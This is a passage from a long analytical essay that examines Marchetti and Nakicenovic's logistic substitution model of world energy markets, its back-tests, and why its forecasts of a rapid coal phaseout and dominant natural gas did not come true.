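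Peterka plotted the ratios for wood, coal, oil and natural gas over 110 years and judged them very close to straight. The line for gas against oil was horizontal, which made the two fuels equal competitors. As long as it stays horizontal, gas cannot overtake oil. Marchetti and Nakicenovic also found almost the same slope for the two fuels, but in their algorithm oil has to saturate first because it is the older source, so gas can keep growing. The two methods therefore lead to different forecasts for gas from the same history, because Peterka's equations do not take into account the order in which the fuels arrived.

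Later theory has also focused on pairs of competing technologies. In *On the changeover timescales of technology transitions and induced efficiency changes* (2012), the time a transition takes is a property of the pair, and neither technology has a rate of its own. *Integrated assessment modelling as a positive science* (2017) connects this family of equations with the replicator dynamics of evolutionary economics, in which a type spreads as long as its fitness is above average.

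### Models for market economies

Bernard Spinrad, a nuclear engineer from Oregon State University who joined IIASA's energy programme in 1978, objected to Peterka's budget equation in *A Generalized Model for Market Substitution* (1979). He pointed out that in capital-intensive industries the price exceeds the operating cost of almost every technology, so the equation implies that even uneconomic technologies would grow exponentially. He corrected this by counting as a cost the capital that each technology needs to keep up with the industry's growth. The correction did not change the equations for market shares.

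Spinrad's second, more fundamental objection was to Peterka's assumption that every industry pays for exactly its own growth. Under that assumption, no capital flows in or out of an industry, and its price must cover costs and expansion with nothing left over. Spinrad recognized this as the pricing principle of centrally planned economies. In a market economy, investors move money to wherever it earns the most, so Peterka's theory fitted the Soviet Union better than the United States. Most of the detailed examples in Marchetti and Nakicenovic's study, however, came from Western countries.

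In his 1980 report, Spinrad looked for a principle that would also suit market economies. He argued that investors don't put all their money into the best technology at once because they prefer what others have already built, where experience makes the cost estimates more reliable. A technology's expansion should then be proportional to its existing capacity multiplied by some measure of its economic merit. In Peterka's model, this measure is profit per dollar of capital. Spinrad tried two others. His "cost model" uses earnings above the normal return on capital, and his "price model" uses the inverse of the price needed to cover a technology's costs and give investors the return they expect.

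He compared the models on three invented power technologies. The first was cheap to build and expensive to run, the second cost more to build and less to run, and the third went further in the same direction. They roughly resembled fossil, nuclear and solar power. In an industry expanding by 7.5% a year, including the replacement of old plants, the second technology fared as follows:

| Model | What happens to the second technology |
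|---|---|
| Peterka's model | Loses share |
| Cost model | Gains share very rapidly |
| Price model, low expected return | Gains share slowly |
| Price model, high expected return | Loses share slowly |

The technologies were the same in every row, so whether the second one won depended on the choice of economic theory. In the price model, it depended on the return investors expected. When they wanted 1% a year above normal dividends and interest, a kilowatt-year of electricity from the second technology could sell for $204, against $220 from the first. When they wanted 4%, the price was $258 from the second and $253 from the first, because the second needed more capital.

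Spinrad rejected the cost model because it gave very fast substitution even in stagnant industries and became unstable when the extra return was close to zero. He also disliked that Peterka's model penalized expensive plants most in fast-growing industries, which usually attract capital easily. He preferred the price model because its results looked reasonable. None of the calculations used historical data, and he warned that both Peterka's model and his own were only suggestions until someone checked them against reality.

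The price model would also make constant slopes harder to explain. Its rate of substitution depends on how fast the industry builds new plants, so a slowdown in energy demand would flatten the lines even if costs stayed the same. In Peterka's simplest case, market growth does not affect shares.

Later modellers kept the logistic equations but dropped the constant slopes. *FTT:Power* (2012) presents a model of the world's power sector in which technologies replace one another gradually in 20 regions, at rates that depend on local costs. It also includes the depletion of natural resources, which Marchetti thought had no effect on substitution. Such a model can be used to estimate how a tax or a shortage changes substitution, but it requires cost data for every technology and region, whereas Marchetti's lines can be drawn from only two past market shares.

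## The fits and back-tests that made the method persuasive

By 1979 Marchetti and Nakicenovic had fitted their model to dozens of energy markets. They had also run back-tests, in which they fitted the lines to only the early data and compared the results with what happened later. The back-tests are better evidence than the fits, because a model fitted to the whole history can match it without being able to forecast.

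### Three hundred fits

Marchetti and Nakicenovic produced about 300 examples covering 30 markets or parts of markets, including the world as a whole, the United States, Canada, Japan and much of Western Europe. One example followed the competition between electricity, piped gas and district heating in West Germany. The data typically spanned 20 to 130 years.

In the world market, the model gives wood, oil and gas each a line with two constants, and coal gets the remaining share. Six constants therefore reproduce the shares of four fuels over more than a century that included two world wars and a depression. This is impressive, but less so than the amount of data suggests, because even at its fastest a world energy source gains only about one percentage point a year. Each annual figure is therefore largely the same as the one before, and a century of them provides far fewer than a hundred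 independent checks.

Marchetti and Nakicenovic wrote that the fit was good in all 300 examples, so they chose which ones to print mainly for their teaching value. They judged the fit largely by eye, writing, for example, that the world chart "appears perfect".

Some of the good fits depended on allowances for awkward data. In West Germany, oil stayed at about 1% of the market for half a century and then jumped to 3% in the 1930s. Marchetti and Nakicenovic could not explain the jump, and took the long flat stretch as a sign that logistic growth starts only at a few percent. In France, the curves twisted during the Second World War. Marchetti and Nakicenovic suggested that everything would fit again if one left out the five war years, as though the French energy system had hibernated. American coal fell far below its line in the depression, and they left that unexplained too. Each allowance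 may be reasonable, but together they make it hard to say what would have counted as a bad fit.

Nakicenovic (1985) was more candid about poor fits in *Patterns of Change*, a later study of the United States. When he counted the feed of horses and other draft animals as an energy source, coal and oil left their long-term lines in the 1940s and 1950s, and some departures lasted more than twenty years. He blamed this partly on the data, because figures for traditional fuels were rough and, before 1950, available only at five-year intervals. When he left out animal feed, he found that the model described American energy use since 1800 "with great precision".

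*Technology substitution in the energy market*, a study from outside IIASA by Terneus Escudero, Coppola and Marschoff, compared the logistic model with data from several countries and found that the data had scattered more widely around it in recent decades.

### American oil, forecast from the 1930s

Marchetti presented the earliest back-test in his Moscow lecture. He took American data from the 1930s, calculated oil's share of the country's energy up to 1970 and compared the results with the statistics. The two agreed to within 1%, even after oil's share had begun to level off. He did not think a closer match was possible, because he expected errors of at least 1% in the statistics.

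Coal's share of the American market had peaked around 1920, so by the 1930s oil was the oldest source still growing and received the residual share. This is why the calculation could predict the levelling-off, which a straight line for oil alone would have missed. But it also means the back-test checked only the sum of the other lines. If the line for coal had been three points too high and the one for gas three points too low, the forecast for oil would still have been exact.

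The lecture is inconsistent about which years Marchetti used. The text says 1930 to 1935, but the chart and its caption say 1930 to 1940. The difference matters because a slope measured over a few years is much less certain. If a forecaster fits a line by least squares to *n* consecutive years, and the errors in the data are independent, the standard error of the slope is

σ / √[n(n² − 1)/12]

where σ is the typical error of a single point on the logistic scale. The divisor is 4.2 for the six years from 1930 to 1935 and 10.5 for the eleven years from 1930 to 1940, so the shorter period makes the slope 2.5 times as uncertain.

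A fuel's share might rise from 10% of the market in the mid-1930s to 30% in 1970, with each yearly figure off by about 1% of its value. Even if the fuel followed a perfectly straight line, a forecast for 1970 from the six-year period would typically be off by about 2 percentage points, compared with about 0.8 points from eleven years of data. If Marchetti used only the data up to 1935, luck probably helped him come within 1%, but if he used the data up to 1940, his result is about what straight lines and good statistics would produce.

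Marchetti concluded from this back-test that oil's contribution in 1965 had been "completely predetermined" thirty years before, as long as no new source became important in the meantime. He also wrote that an energy source's whole destiny seemed to be settled in its "first childhood". The back-test does not support this second claim, because by the 1930s oil had been competing in the American market for about half a century.

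Marchetti and Nakicenovic went further in 1978, claiming that someone in 1900 could have predicted with good precision that coal would peak in the United States around 1920 and oil around 1960. To predict the oil peak, this forecaster would have needed a reliable slope for natural gas, which had entered the market only in the 1880s and still had a small share.

The 1930s were also an odd decade to extrapolate from, because coal's share was unusually low during the depression and oil's was correspondingly high. If oil then stayed above its long-term line into the 1950s, as Nakicenovic's later chart suggests, a line fitted to the depression years may have forecast it better than one fitted to the whole century. Someone forecasting in 1935 could not have known which line would forecast better.

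### The world from twenty years of data

For the world market, Marchetti and Nakicenovic fitted their lines to data from 1900 to 1920 and ran the model over the whole period up to 1974. They found "extraordinary agreement" with the data outside those twenty years, except that the model's share for natural gas was off by about 7 percentage points at the end. They did not think this was bad for a forecast fifty years ahead that started from a small share and spanned a depression and a war.

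The method did much better than a forecast of no change would have. On the line fitted to all the data, oil had about 7% of the world market in 1920. By 1970 it had more than 40%, so a forecast of constant shares would have been wrong by over 30 percentage points. Anticipating such a large change from data that ended in 1920 is the study's most impressive result.

The 7-point error for gas was a third of its 1970 market share, which was about 21% on the line fitted to all the data. The forecast shares and the actual shares each add up to 100%, so the combined forecast for the other fuels must have been off by 7 points in the opposite direction.

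The formula for the slope suggests that such an error is unsurprising. Suppose that the yearly figures for gas between 1900 and 1920 were each off by about 10% of their value, and that gas followed a straight line to 21% in 1970. The 95% range for a forecast made in 1920 would then run from about 15% to 30%. The range would be wider if the errors drifted over time, as they might if statisticians carried old estimates forward. The error for gas therefore isn't evidence against a straight line, but the back-test was too weak to detect a moderate bend.

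Marchetti and Nakicenovic admitted that the long-term slope for gas may not have been established by 1920. Gas then had a 2% share, the level at which they said a new source's growth usually slows. If the growth of gas had slowed after 1920, the forecast would have been much worse.

The back-test also relied on some hindsight. The slopes came only from data up to 1920, but Marchetti and Nakicenovic had worked out the rules for combining the lines from a few cases, using history up to the 1970s. A forecaster in 1920 would not have known to give the residual to the oldest growing source, or when to end its saturation phase. The forecaster also could not have known that no new source would take a significant share before 1970, whereas Marchetti and Nakicenovic knew that nuclear power had come too late to do so.

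The back-test still has some value, since rules chosen to suit a few cases could easily have failed on others. They reported that the rules worked for virtually every case they analysed. But the back-test shows only that the slopes were stable once the right rules were known. To test the rules as well, they would have needed data from after they chose them.

The executive summary of the 1978 study includes another test, based on Peterka's equations rather than on straight lines. The IIASA team used world data from 1945 to 1971 to reconstruct the earlier history, with wood and coal combined into a single competitor. They wanted to check the common belief that the economy had changed fundamentally after the Second World War. If it had, the post-war data should have reconstructed the earlier years poorly. The team presented the result as a sign of stable underlying forces.

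However, running the model backward is much easier than running it forward. The share of any growing source shrinks toward zero as the model goes back in time, and the error in percentage points shrinks with it. Suppose a source has 7.5% of the market and a slope of 0.048 a year, but the forecaster uses a slope that is a fifth too low. The estimated share 45 years later is then 31% instead of 41%, while the estimate for 45 years earlier is 1.4% instead of 0.9%. A successful reconstruction of the past is therefore weak evidence of how well the same slopes would forecast.

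### Leaving out firewood

When Marchetti and Nakicenovic left out firewood, the curves for the other fuels moved by no more than a few percent of the market. They concluded that part of the data was enough to reveal how the whole market worked.

Some of this agreement follows from arithmetic. The ratio of oil to coal, for example, is the same whether or not the total includes wood. But the shares themselves change. If wood has half of the market, removing it doubles every other share, which raises a fuel with 1% to only 2% but a fuel with 40% to 80%. The two sets of curves can therefore agree closely for oil and gas when their shares were small, and for all fuels once wood had become unimportant, but not for coal in the nineteenth century, when wood was still a major source.

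The test also does not help to judge how well the curve fits wood use. If statistical offices had filled the gaps in their records with smooth estimates, a smooth curve would fit those estimates well regardless of how much wood people actually burned.

The American firewood data had the opposite problem. Wood's share departed from its line in the 1930s, where the series switched from one data source to another. Marchetti and Nakicenovic attributed the departure to this switch. Their explanation is plausible, but it means we can learn little about how people replaced wood from either a good fit or a bad one.

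### How uncertain a logistic fit is

Marchetti and Nakicenovic usually drew one line for each energy source, with no range around it. They compared a faster and a slower line for nuclear power, but for the other sources they did not show how far the data allowed the slope to vary. Peterka had developed a version of his theory that could quantify a forecast's uncertainty, so the IIASA team had a way to calculate such ranges.

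The forecaster Theodore Modis later studied the problem with Alain Debecker. In *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (2007), Modis estimated that he had fitted between 15,000 and 20,000 such curves to real data in 22 years. In *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (1994), he and Debecker generated artificial data with known errors, fitted about 35,000 curves to them and measured how far the results differed from the true values. Each curve had three unknowns: its speed, its timing and its ceiling, the level where growth stops. Their rule of thumb was that if the data cover at least half of the curve and each point is accurate to within 10%, the estimated ceiling will be within 20% of the true one in nine cases out of ten.

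Marchetti's lines have only two unknowns because he assumed a ceiling of 100% of the market instead of estimating it. This makes the fits look more certain. The data could not have confirmed the assumption for natural gas, which had covered only about a quarter of its supposed curve by 1974. Debecker and Modis's rule requires at least half of the curve, and even then the true ceiling could easily be 20% lower.

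A ceiling estimated from early data would have been unreliable. Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, found that standard fitting methods tend to put the ceiling too low, even when the data cover 30% of the curve, and that their estimates vary widely. A forecaster in 1974 could therefore either assume that gas would take the whole market unless a newer source stopped its growth, or estimate a lower ceiling that was likely to be wrong.

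Wagenvoort also shows how much more demanding back-tests have become. He assembled 120 histories of technologies, some measured as market shares and others as quantities. He made forecasts from the early part of each history and checked whether the later data fell inside the forecast ranges as often as they should. The best curve for this purpose was asymmetrical about its midpoint, unlike the logistic. The ranges can be very wide. For world solar power in 2050, the top of his 90% range is 36 times the bottom.

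Wagenvoort's results show that technologies grow regularly enough for S-curves to be useful, which supports part of Marchetti's approach, but they do not justify drawing a single line half a century into the future without a range around it.

### What Marchetti and Nakicenovic claimed

Marchetti and Nakicenovic were sometimes cautious about their forecasts and sometimes very confident. Their 1979 summary calls the attempt "exploratory" because the projections so often contradicted accepted opinion. They defended using a new tool outside its natural range as a legitimate way to find its limits. The 1978 summary had more bluntly described forecasting as an improper, though permissible, use of the model. They also thought they had raised more problems than they had solved, and took this as a sign of a fertile field.

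In their main 1978 report, Marchetti and Nakicenovic wrote that the back-test supported projections into the future, or at least helped to keep scenarios consistent. The summary from the same year says that the back-test on world data strongly supports using the method to forecast. Their 1979 report no longer includes the weaker claim about consistency, and its preface suggests that the model's success with past data gives it "great predictive power".

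They toned down their most famous remark. In 1978 they suspected the energy system of having a schedule, a will and a clock, but in 1979 they wrote only that it was as though the system had them. The back-tests give some support for a schedule, since the slopes of oil and gas had been fairly steady for fifty years, but the tests cannot show that the schedule would continue.

Other researchers soon applied the results to policy. *Market penetration characteristics for energy production and atmospheric carbon dioxide growth*, published in *Science* in 1979, estimated how quickly the world could cut fossil fuel use, based on how long new energy sources take to gain market share. It concluded that energy policy had to change immediately to avoid major climatic changes in the next century, but warned that the method was new to the study of energy and might not be valid for predicting trends.

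Laurmann (1985) wrote in *Market penetration of primary energy and its role in the Greenhouse warming problem* that Marchetti's idea had been influential. Marchetti held that new energy sources need 50 to 100 years to spread and that nothing can shorten that time. If so, the long-term effect of carbon dioxide on the climate deserved serious attention. But Laurmann wrote that ten years after Marchetti introduced the idea, nobody had established whether it was true.

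## Coal: the decline that stopped

Marchetti and Nakicenovic put "a relatively rapid phaseout of coal" first in their list of predictions that set their model apart from the literature of the 1970s. Coal had been losing share for about half a century, so the forecast only required the loss to continue. They predicted that coal would supply about 10% of world energy in 2000. *Energy scenarios* (Devezas, LePoire and colleagues, 2008) puts the actual share at about 25%, and the energy scholar Vaclav Smil puts it at just under 24% in *The Pace of Energy Transitions*. Coal's share had risen to nearly 29% by 2008 and was 27.7% in 2025.

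These figures leave out firewood, but including it would make little difference. Even if wood had supplied a tenth of all energy in 2000, coal's share would have been about 22% instead of 24%.

In his Moscow lecture, Marchetti called a resurgence of coal improbable. He said this view provoked very nasty reactions from everybody except coal people, who seemed relieved to be spared a task they could not manage.

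### The coal line since 1965

Oil overtook coal as the world's largest energy source in 1965. Coal's share kept falling quickly, to about 27% in 1973. It then lost only three or four percentage points in the rest of the century, and began to rise in 2001.

The slopes on the logistic scale show how abrupt the change was. They follow from Smil's shares up to 2008 and, for 2025, from the Energy Institute's data under the substitution method, which the institute's review also used in 2008:

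| Period | Coal's share | Slope per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1950–1973 | 60% to 27% | −0.061 |
| 1973–2000, as forecast | 27% to 10% | −0.045 |
| 1973–2000, actual | 27% to 24% | −0.006 |
| 2000–2008 | 24% to 29% | +0.032 |
| 2008–2025 | 29% to 25.6% | −0.010 |

Between 1973 and 2000, coal declined at about an eighth of the pace that the forecast required.

Researchers disagree about when energy shares began to depart from Marchetti's lines. Modis (2024), in *Forecasting the Mix of World Energy Needs by mid-21st Century*, added data up to 2020 to Marchetti's 1987 version of the chart. He found that coal began to stray from its line in the mid-1960s and that the gap later widened. Smil dates the departure to the years after 1973, and Devezas and colleagues see the shares of several energy sources flattening from the mid-1980s.

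Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a break. Modis looked for the first visible gap, while Devezas and colleagues described when the shares had almost stopped moving. The average slope from 1950 to 1973 is steep, but a bend in the last eight years might not show in a 23-year average. If there was a bend, it was too slight to worry Marchetti and Nakicenovic, whose data ran to 1974 and who thought the fit looked perfect.

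By the 1990s the gap was too large to overlook. According to Modis, supporters of the method generally expected the market to correct such deviations soon. That was reasonable at first, since American coal had returned to its line after the depression of the 1930s, although the return took about twenty years. Coal has now been off its world line for about half a century.

Coal's share has been falling slowly again since 2008. At the present slope it would reach 10% in the 2130s. The change in accounting rules does not explain the slow pace, because figures that use the physical energy content method throughout give almost the same slope. Evans and Nam report that coal use grew by 6% over the past decade, which implies a share of about 30% in 2015, compared with 27.7% in 2025. Coal may have begun a new decline, but at less than a quarter of the forecast slope. The period is too short and the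 change too small to show whether the new path is straight.

### Why growing demand does not rescue the forecast

Marchetti's forecast was wrong about coal's share of energy use. The world now burns more coal than ever, which fits his remark that a fuel can be phased out without a fall in production, but that remark concerns amounts and does not excuse the error about the share.

The forecast also implied that the world would burn 37% less coal in 2000 than in 1973. Coal's share of energy use was to fall from 27% to 10% over those 27 years, an average decline of 3.6% a year, while Marchetti assumed that total energy use would grow by only 2% a year.

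Smil reports that coal supplied twice as much energy in 2008 as in 1973. Because its share was 27% in 1973 and 29% in 2008, total energy use must have grown by about 86%, or 1.8% a year. Marchetti's assumption about total demand was therefore nearly right, and almost all of the error came from his forecast of coal's share. If coal had stayed on the forecast line until 2008, it would have had about 7% of the market and supplied half as much energy as in 1973, a quarter of what it actually supplied.

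The gap has since widened. Extended to 2025 at the same slope, the line gives coal 3.5% of the market, or 21 exajoules of that year's total, but the world used 166 exajoules of coal. The IEA's *Coal Mid-Year Update 2026* puts 2025 consumption at 8.84 billion tonnes and forecasts another record of 8.94 billion tonnes for 2026.

Coal use seemed to have peaked in 2014, at about 161 exajoules. It dipped afterwards, but the 2025 figure is 2.8% higher than the 2014 figure.

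### A growing market for coal in power stations

Coal lost many of its old customers, such as railways and households, but it kept power stations, and demand for electricity grew faster than total energy demand. Electricity demand has done so in all but two years of this century, according to the Energy Institute.

Power generation now accounts for about two-thirds of the world's coal use, as Mysteel (2026) reports in *IEA: Global coal demand growth slows to 0.4% in 2025*. That is roughly 110 exajoules, or 18% of all primary energy. Coal burned in power stations alone has a larger share of the energy market than Marchetti and Nakicenovic expected all coal to have by 2000.

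A fuel's overall share can rise while its share of every segment falls, if the segment where its share is highest grows enough. Suppose power stations use 25% of all primary energy, and coal provides 40% of their fuel and 15% of the energy used elsewhere, which gives it an overall share of 21.3%. If power stations grow to 40% of the market while coal falls to 38% of their fuel and 12% of the energy used elsewhere, its overall share rises to 22.4%. A model that treats energy as one market cannot represent this, because it includes only the overall share.

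Coal partly fits this pattern. According to Smil, it supplied 40% of the world's electricity around 2008. By 2025 its share had fallen to 33%, slightly less than that of renewables, according to Energy Connects' *Renewables Topped Coal in Global Power Mix in 2025, Ember Says* (2026). Coal's share of all energy fell much less, by about three percentage points.

Marchetti and Nakicenovic had seen a hint of the problem in West Germany, where their lines for the whole energy market showed coal and lignite being phased out fairly fast, but their lines for electricity generation showed a slower decline. They found the two forecasts consistent, assuming that less than half of the country's primary energy would go into electricity in 2000. The check did not test what would happen to coal worldwide if electricity kept expanding.

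Power stations may now be contributing less to coal's growth. The IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* reports that coal-fired generation fell by about 0.5% worldwide in 2025. Total coal use still rose, partly because Indonesia used coal to produce nickel and China used it to make chemicals.

### What the oil shocks did

World oil consumption grew by 7.8% a year before 1973 and by 2.2% a year after the first oil shock. After the second, in 1979, consumption fell and took ten years to recover. The Energy Institute says coal, gas and nuclear power replaced part of the lost oil. Power companies, for example, gradually stopped burning oil.

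The logistic substitution model could not represent coal taking share from oil, because it assumes that a declining fuel never recovers. In the model, any share that oil lost had to go to gas or to a newer source.

Contrary to what Marchetti and Nakicenovic expected, the shocks do seem to have mattered, since coal's decline slowed sharply after 1973. But they cannot be the whole explanation. Devezas and colleagues give these forecasts and outcomes for the end of the century:

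| Source | Forecast share | Actual share | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 10% | 25% | +15 |
| Oil | 25% | 37% | +12 |
| Natural gas | 52% | 25% | −27 |

Oil lost share after the shocks, but it still ended the century well above its forecast. Coal's extra 15 points therefore correspond to part of the share that gas was supposed to gain and did not, rather than to an unexpectedly rapid decline in oil. The oil shocks help explain why buyers looked for alternatives to oil, but not why so many chose coal over gas.

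A more recent shock has also helped coal. In December 2025 the IEA expected world coal demand to fall slightly in 2026. War in the Middle East then cut shipments of liquefied natural gas through the Strait of Hormuz, gas prices rose, and power companies with spare coal plants ran them more. The agency now expects coal demand to grow by 1.2% in 2026, although it attributes part of the change to the weather. It forecasts a fall of 0.4% in 2027 if gas shipments recover. That would make the shock a short disturbance of the kind Marchetti described, unlike the lasting change after 1973.

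### China and India

Coal's share rose after 2000 mainly because of China's rapid industrialization, which made coal the largest source of growth in world energy supply between 1996 and 2005. The oil shocks also cannot explain this rise.

China's coal use more than tripled between 2000 and 2024, according to *Behind The Green Facade, Coal Powers China* (2026), by the American Energy Alliance, an advocacy group. The Energy Institute's figure for 2024 is 92 exajoules, so the increase was more than 61 exajoules. All countries other than China and India used a combined 51 exajoules in 2025.

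India's coal use has also grown, by 3.6% a year over the past decade. The country now burns 14% of the world's coal, compared with China's 56%.

Both countries have large coal mines and too little oil. China imported 73% of its oil in 2025 but only about 11% of its coal. India imported 86% of its oil, while its own mines covered about 78% of its coal demand. This counts against Marchetti's argument that reserves do not affect substitution. Europe and America did turn to oil while they still had plenty of coal, as he said, but oil was then cheap and its supply seemed secure. A country that industrializes after two oil shocks has more reason to use the fuel it can mine at home.

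The growth has slowed. In 2025 China's coal use was flat and India's rose by only 0.6%. Coal-fired generation fell in both countries in the same year for the first time in half a century. New renewable power caused much of the decline in China. In India, an early and unusually strong monsoon reduced the demand for cooling, so the decline there may not last.

### Did the line hold anywhere?

If China and India were the only reason for the failure, coal should have followed its old line elsewhere. The Energy Institute's data allow a rough check:

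| | Coal's share of the area's energy, 2025 | Area's share of world coal use, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| World | 27.7% | 100% |
| China | 56.9% | 55.6% |
| India | 59.0% | 13.9% |
| World without China and India | 12.7% | 30.5% |
| Japan | 26.5% | 2.6% |
| United States | 9.3% | 5.3% |
| European Union | 8.8% | 2.8% |
| United Kingdom | 0.8% | 0.03% |

Outside China and India, coal supplies 12.7% of energy, less than half its world share. But the forecast had coal's world share falling to 12.7% in about 1994. Japan is an exception among rich countries. Coal still supplies more than a quarter of its energy, although Marchetti and Nakicenovic described oil as replacing coal there.

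Coal declined in Western Europe, as forecast, but it lasted longer than predicted. Marchetti and Nakicenovic expected it to disappear from the Netherlands in 1980 and from Belgium around 2000. In 2025 it still had 6.0% of the Dutch market and 5.5% of the Belgian one.

The United Kingdom comes closest to a full phaseout. Coal supplied 90% of its energy in 1950. By 1970 oil had half of the market and gas had a tenth, which left at most 40% for coal. A straight line through those two points reaches 1% in about 2002. Coal's actual share was 1.6% in 2024 and 0.8% in 2025, so it fell below 1% more than twenty years later than the line predicted.

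American coal did not follow a single line. When Marchetti and Nakicenovic wrote, the country had been mining about half a billion tons a year for fifty years, or at most 15 exajoules annually. According to Smil, coal still generated almost half of American electricity in 2008. Coal's share was about 1.9 trillion kilowatt-hours. Coal plants lose about two-thirds of their heat, so they must have burned about 20 exajoules. Coal use had therefore grown by at least a third. Total American energy use was probably close to the 92 exajoules recorded for 2015, which gives coal a little over a fifth of the market.

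Coal's share of the American market then more than halved in 17 years, as shale drilling made gas abundant. The slope was between 0.05 and 0.06 a year, slightly steeper than in the earlier forecast for the world. A fuel can thus decline as quickly as Marchetti and Nakicenovic expected, but in the United States coal did so a generation later than they expected, after a long period of growth in its use.

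The American decline also depends on prices. When gas prices rose by 50% in 2025, power companies switched back to coal, and coal's share of the country's energy rose from 8.6% to 9.3%. This recovery may be brief, as the IEA expects American coal demand to fall by 7% in 2026.

Coal has been losing share within China too. Smil puts it at 70% of Chinese energy around 2008, and by 2025 it was 57%. The slope is about 0.03 a year, roughly three times as steep as the world's over the same period. The two figures use different accounting methods, but the newer method gives coal a larger share, so the real decline was probably faster. The world share fell more slowly because China's energy use grew faster than everyone else's, from 22.6% of the world total in 2015 to 27.0% in 2025. If China, India and the rest of the world had kept their 2015 shares of total energy use, but had the coal shares they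 reached in 2025, coal's world share would have been 25.1% instead of 27.7%.

The effect is larger over a longer period. In 1965 the members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, used 70% of the world's energy. They now use 37%. Coal supplies 11% of their energy and 37% of everyone else's. If energy use had grown equally fast in both groups since 1965, these coal shares would give coal 19% of world energy in 2025. The shift of energy use toward poorer countries that rely more on coal therefore accounts for about a third of the gap between coal's actual share and the 3.5% on the extended line.

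## Natural gas: the dominance that did not arrive

Marchetti and Nakicenovic expected natural gas to take most of the market share that coal and oil would lose. Their chart shows gas supplying about half of the world's energy at the turn of the century, and Devezas and colleagues read the value for 2000 as 52%. Gas would then keep growing, since the leading sources on the charts peak at 60 to 70%. Its actual share in 2000 was about 25%. In *The Pace of Energy Transitions*, Smil puts it at 24% for 2008. The Energy Institute's data show 25.1% for both 2024 and 2025. The 2025 share is 23.2% under the substitution method, which is closer to the method behind the older figures.

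According to Smil, gas took 70 years, from 1900 to 1970, to go from 1% to 20% of the market. That is a slope of 0.046 a year on the logistic scale, close to Marchetti and Nakicenovic's fit. Then the growth almost stopped:

| Period | Gas's share | Slope per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1900–1970 | 1% to 20% | +0.046 |
| 1970–2000, as forecast | 20% to 52% | +0.049 |
| 1970–2000, actual | 20% to 25% | +0.010 |
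| 2008–2025 | 24% to 23.2% | −0.003 |

The logistic forecast of gas's share in 2000 was off by 27 percentage points, while a forecast in 1970 that the share would stay at 20% would have been off by 5.

Whether the last slope is positive or negative depends on the accounting method. Under the physical energy content method, the share of gas rose from just under 24% in 2015 to 25.1% in 2025. If that slope continued, gas would reach half of the market in about 2180.

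Modis dates the first departure of gas from its line to the mid-1960s, as he does for coal. The departure must have been small, because gas's share in 1970 was still within about a percentage point of the line fitted in 1978.

### Where the 52% came from

The figure for 2000 comes almost entirely from the gas line, which reaches 54% in that year in the 1978 fit. Coal's falling line led to 10%, and nuclear power had an assumed share of 6%. Because the model kept gas on its line, oil, which was assigned the remaining share, had to lose nearly everything that gas gained beyond coal's losses.

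In the model, oil began to follow its own falling line around 2000, and gas became the residual. The two scenarios that gave nuclear power 6% or 10% of the market in 2000 therefore differ mainly in their results for gas. Marchetti and Nakicenovic explained that faster nuclear growth would take markets into which gas could have expanded, but that it would affect gas only after 2000.

In a rough reconstruction, oil and coal start from their forecast shares of 25% and 10% in 2000, and both fall at 0.045 a year, the slope forecast for coal. By 2025 their shares are about 10% and 3.5%. In the slow nuclear scenario, nuclear power reaches 23% by then, which leaves 64% for gas. In the fast one, it reaches 45%, which leaves only 42%. A difference of four points in the assumption about 2000 has grown to 22 points for gas, and that assumption rested on a few years of data and official building plans.

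Nuclear power grew more slowly than on either line and had 5.2% of the market in 2025. Under the model, gas should have gained from this. If coal and oil had followed the falling lines, and nuclear power and renewables other than hydropower had their actual shares, gas would now have about three-quarters of the market rather than a quarter. A better guess about nuclear power would have made the gas forecast worse, because the share left for gas depended on the decline of coal and oil, which the model had fixed in advance.

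### Was the slope too steep?

Gas often kept its fast early growth until it had about 10% of a market, so the lines fitted to it may have been too steep. Marchetti and Nakicenovic checked this for several countries. For Italy, they refitted the line using only later data and also let nuclear power grow as fast as gas, which they considered improbable. The result was "more acceptable but not very different". For Belgium, they conceded that they might have overestimated gas, but calculated that a less steep line would delay the disappearance of oil by only a few years.

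The forecasts for single countries went well beyond what the gas industry itself hoped for, as they remarked about Italy. The Energy Institute's figures for 2025 show how far gas got:

| Country | What the 1979 charts implied for gas | Gas's share, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | Dominant from about 2000 | 39.5% |
| Italy | Dominant within a decade | 39.1% |
| United States | Dominant for the next fifty years | 35.0% |
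| United Kingdom | Dominant for several decades | 35.0% |
| Belgium | Replaces oil by about 1990 | 22.3% |

Gas is now the largest source only in Canada, where it is narrowly ahead of oil. Our World in Data's *Share of primary energy consumption that comes from gas* (2025) explains that the statistics count fuel for international shipping and aviation as oil consumption. This is part of the reason the Belgian figure is low, since Antwerp is a large port.

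Some of the European forecasts had gas peaking around 2000, so 2025 is a late date to test them. Marchetti and Nakicenovic expected gas to be Western Europe's main energy source by 2000, with oil down to 10%. But even in 2005, when European gas demand was highest at 22.6 exajoules, gas cannot have supplied more than about 28% of the region's energy.

A fast start is a less convincing explanation for the world as a whole. On the fitted line, gas passed 10% of the world market in about 1951, and its share kept nearly the same slope for the next two decades. A simple change in slope at 10% would have been visible in the data.

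The world line could still mask a series of fast starts in individual countries. The United States produced more than half of the world's gas until the mid-1970s. In the 1960s and early 1970s, gas grew very rapidly in one West European country after another. Their combined growth would have kept the world slope up for a while even if gas was slowing in older markets. Marchetti and Nakicenovic did not add up the national figures to check.

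### The methane age

Marchetti became more confident in his forecast in the 1980s, although gas was already falling behind it. In *On the Long-Term History of Energy Markets*, Marchetti (1984) called gas "the fuel of our lifetime". He reached this conclusion by elimination, arguing that new technologies would remain negligible for fifty years whatever governments spent on them, that coal could not return because no substitution he had analysed had shown a revival, and that nuclear power was fifty years behind.

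He also calculated that under this forecast, if total energy use grew by 3% a year, the world would burn gas equivalent to 550 billion tons of coal between 1975 and 2050. Known gas resources were equivalent to 300 billion tons. Marchetti thought that twenty years of searching might double that figure, and he put some hope in the astrophysicist Thomas Gold's hypothesis that methane rises from deep inside the Earth.

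IIASA then held a workshop on the subject in Sopron, Hungary, in May 1986, followed by a book, *The Methane Age*, edited by Lee, Linden and colleagues. Arnulf Grübler and Nakicenovic projected in their chapter that gas would supply more than half of the world's energy after the end of the century. They gave nuclear power an even slower start than the 1979 forecast had, with 3% of the market in 1990, although they reported that it had already reached 3.5% in 1982.

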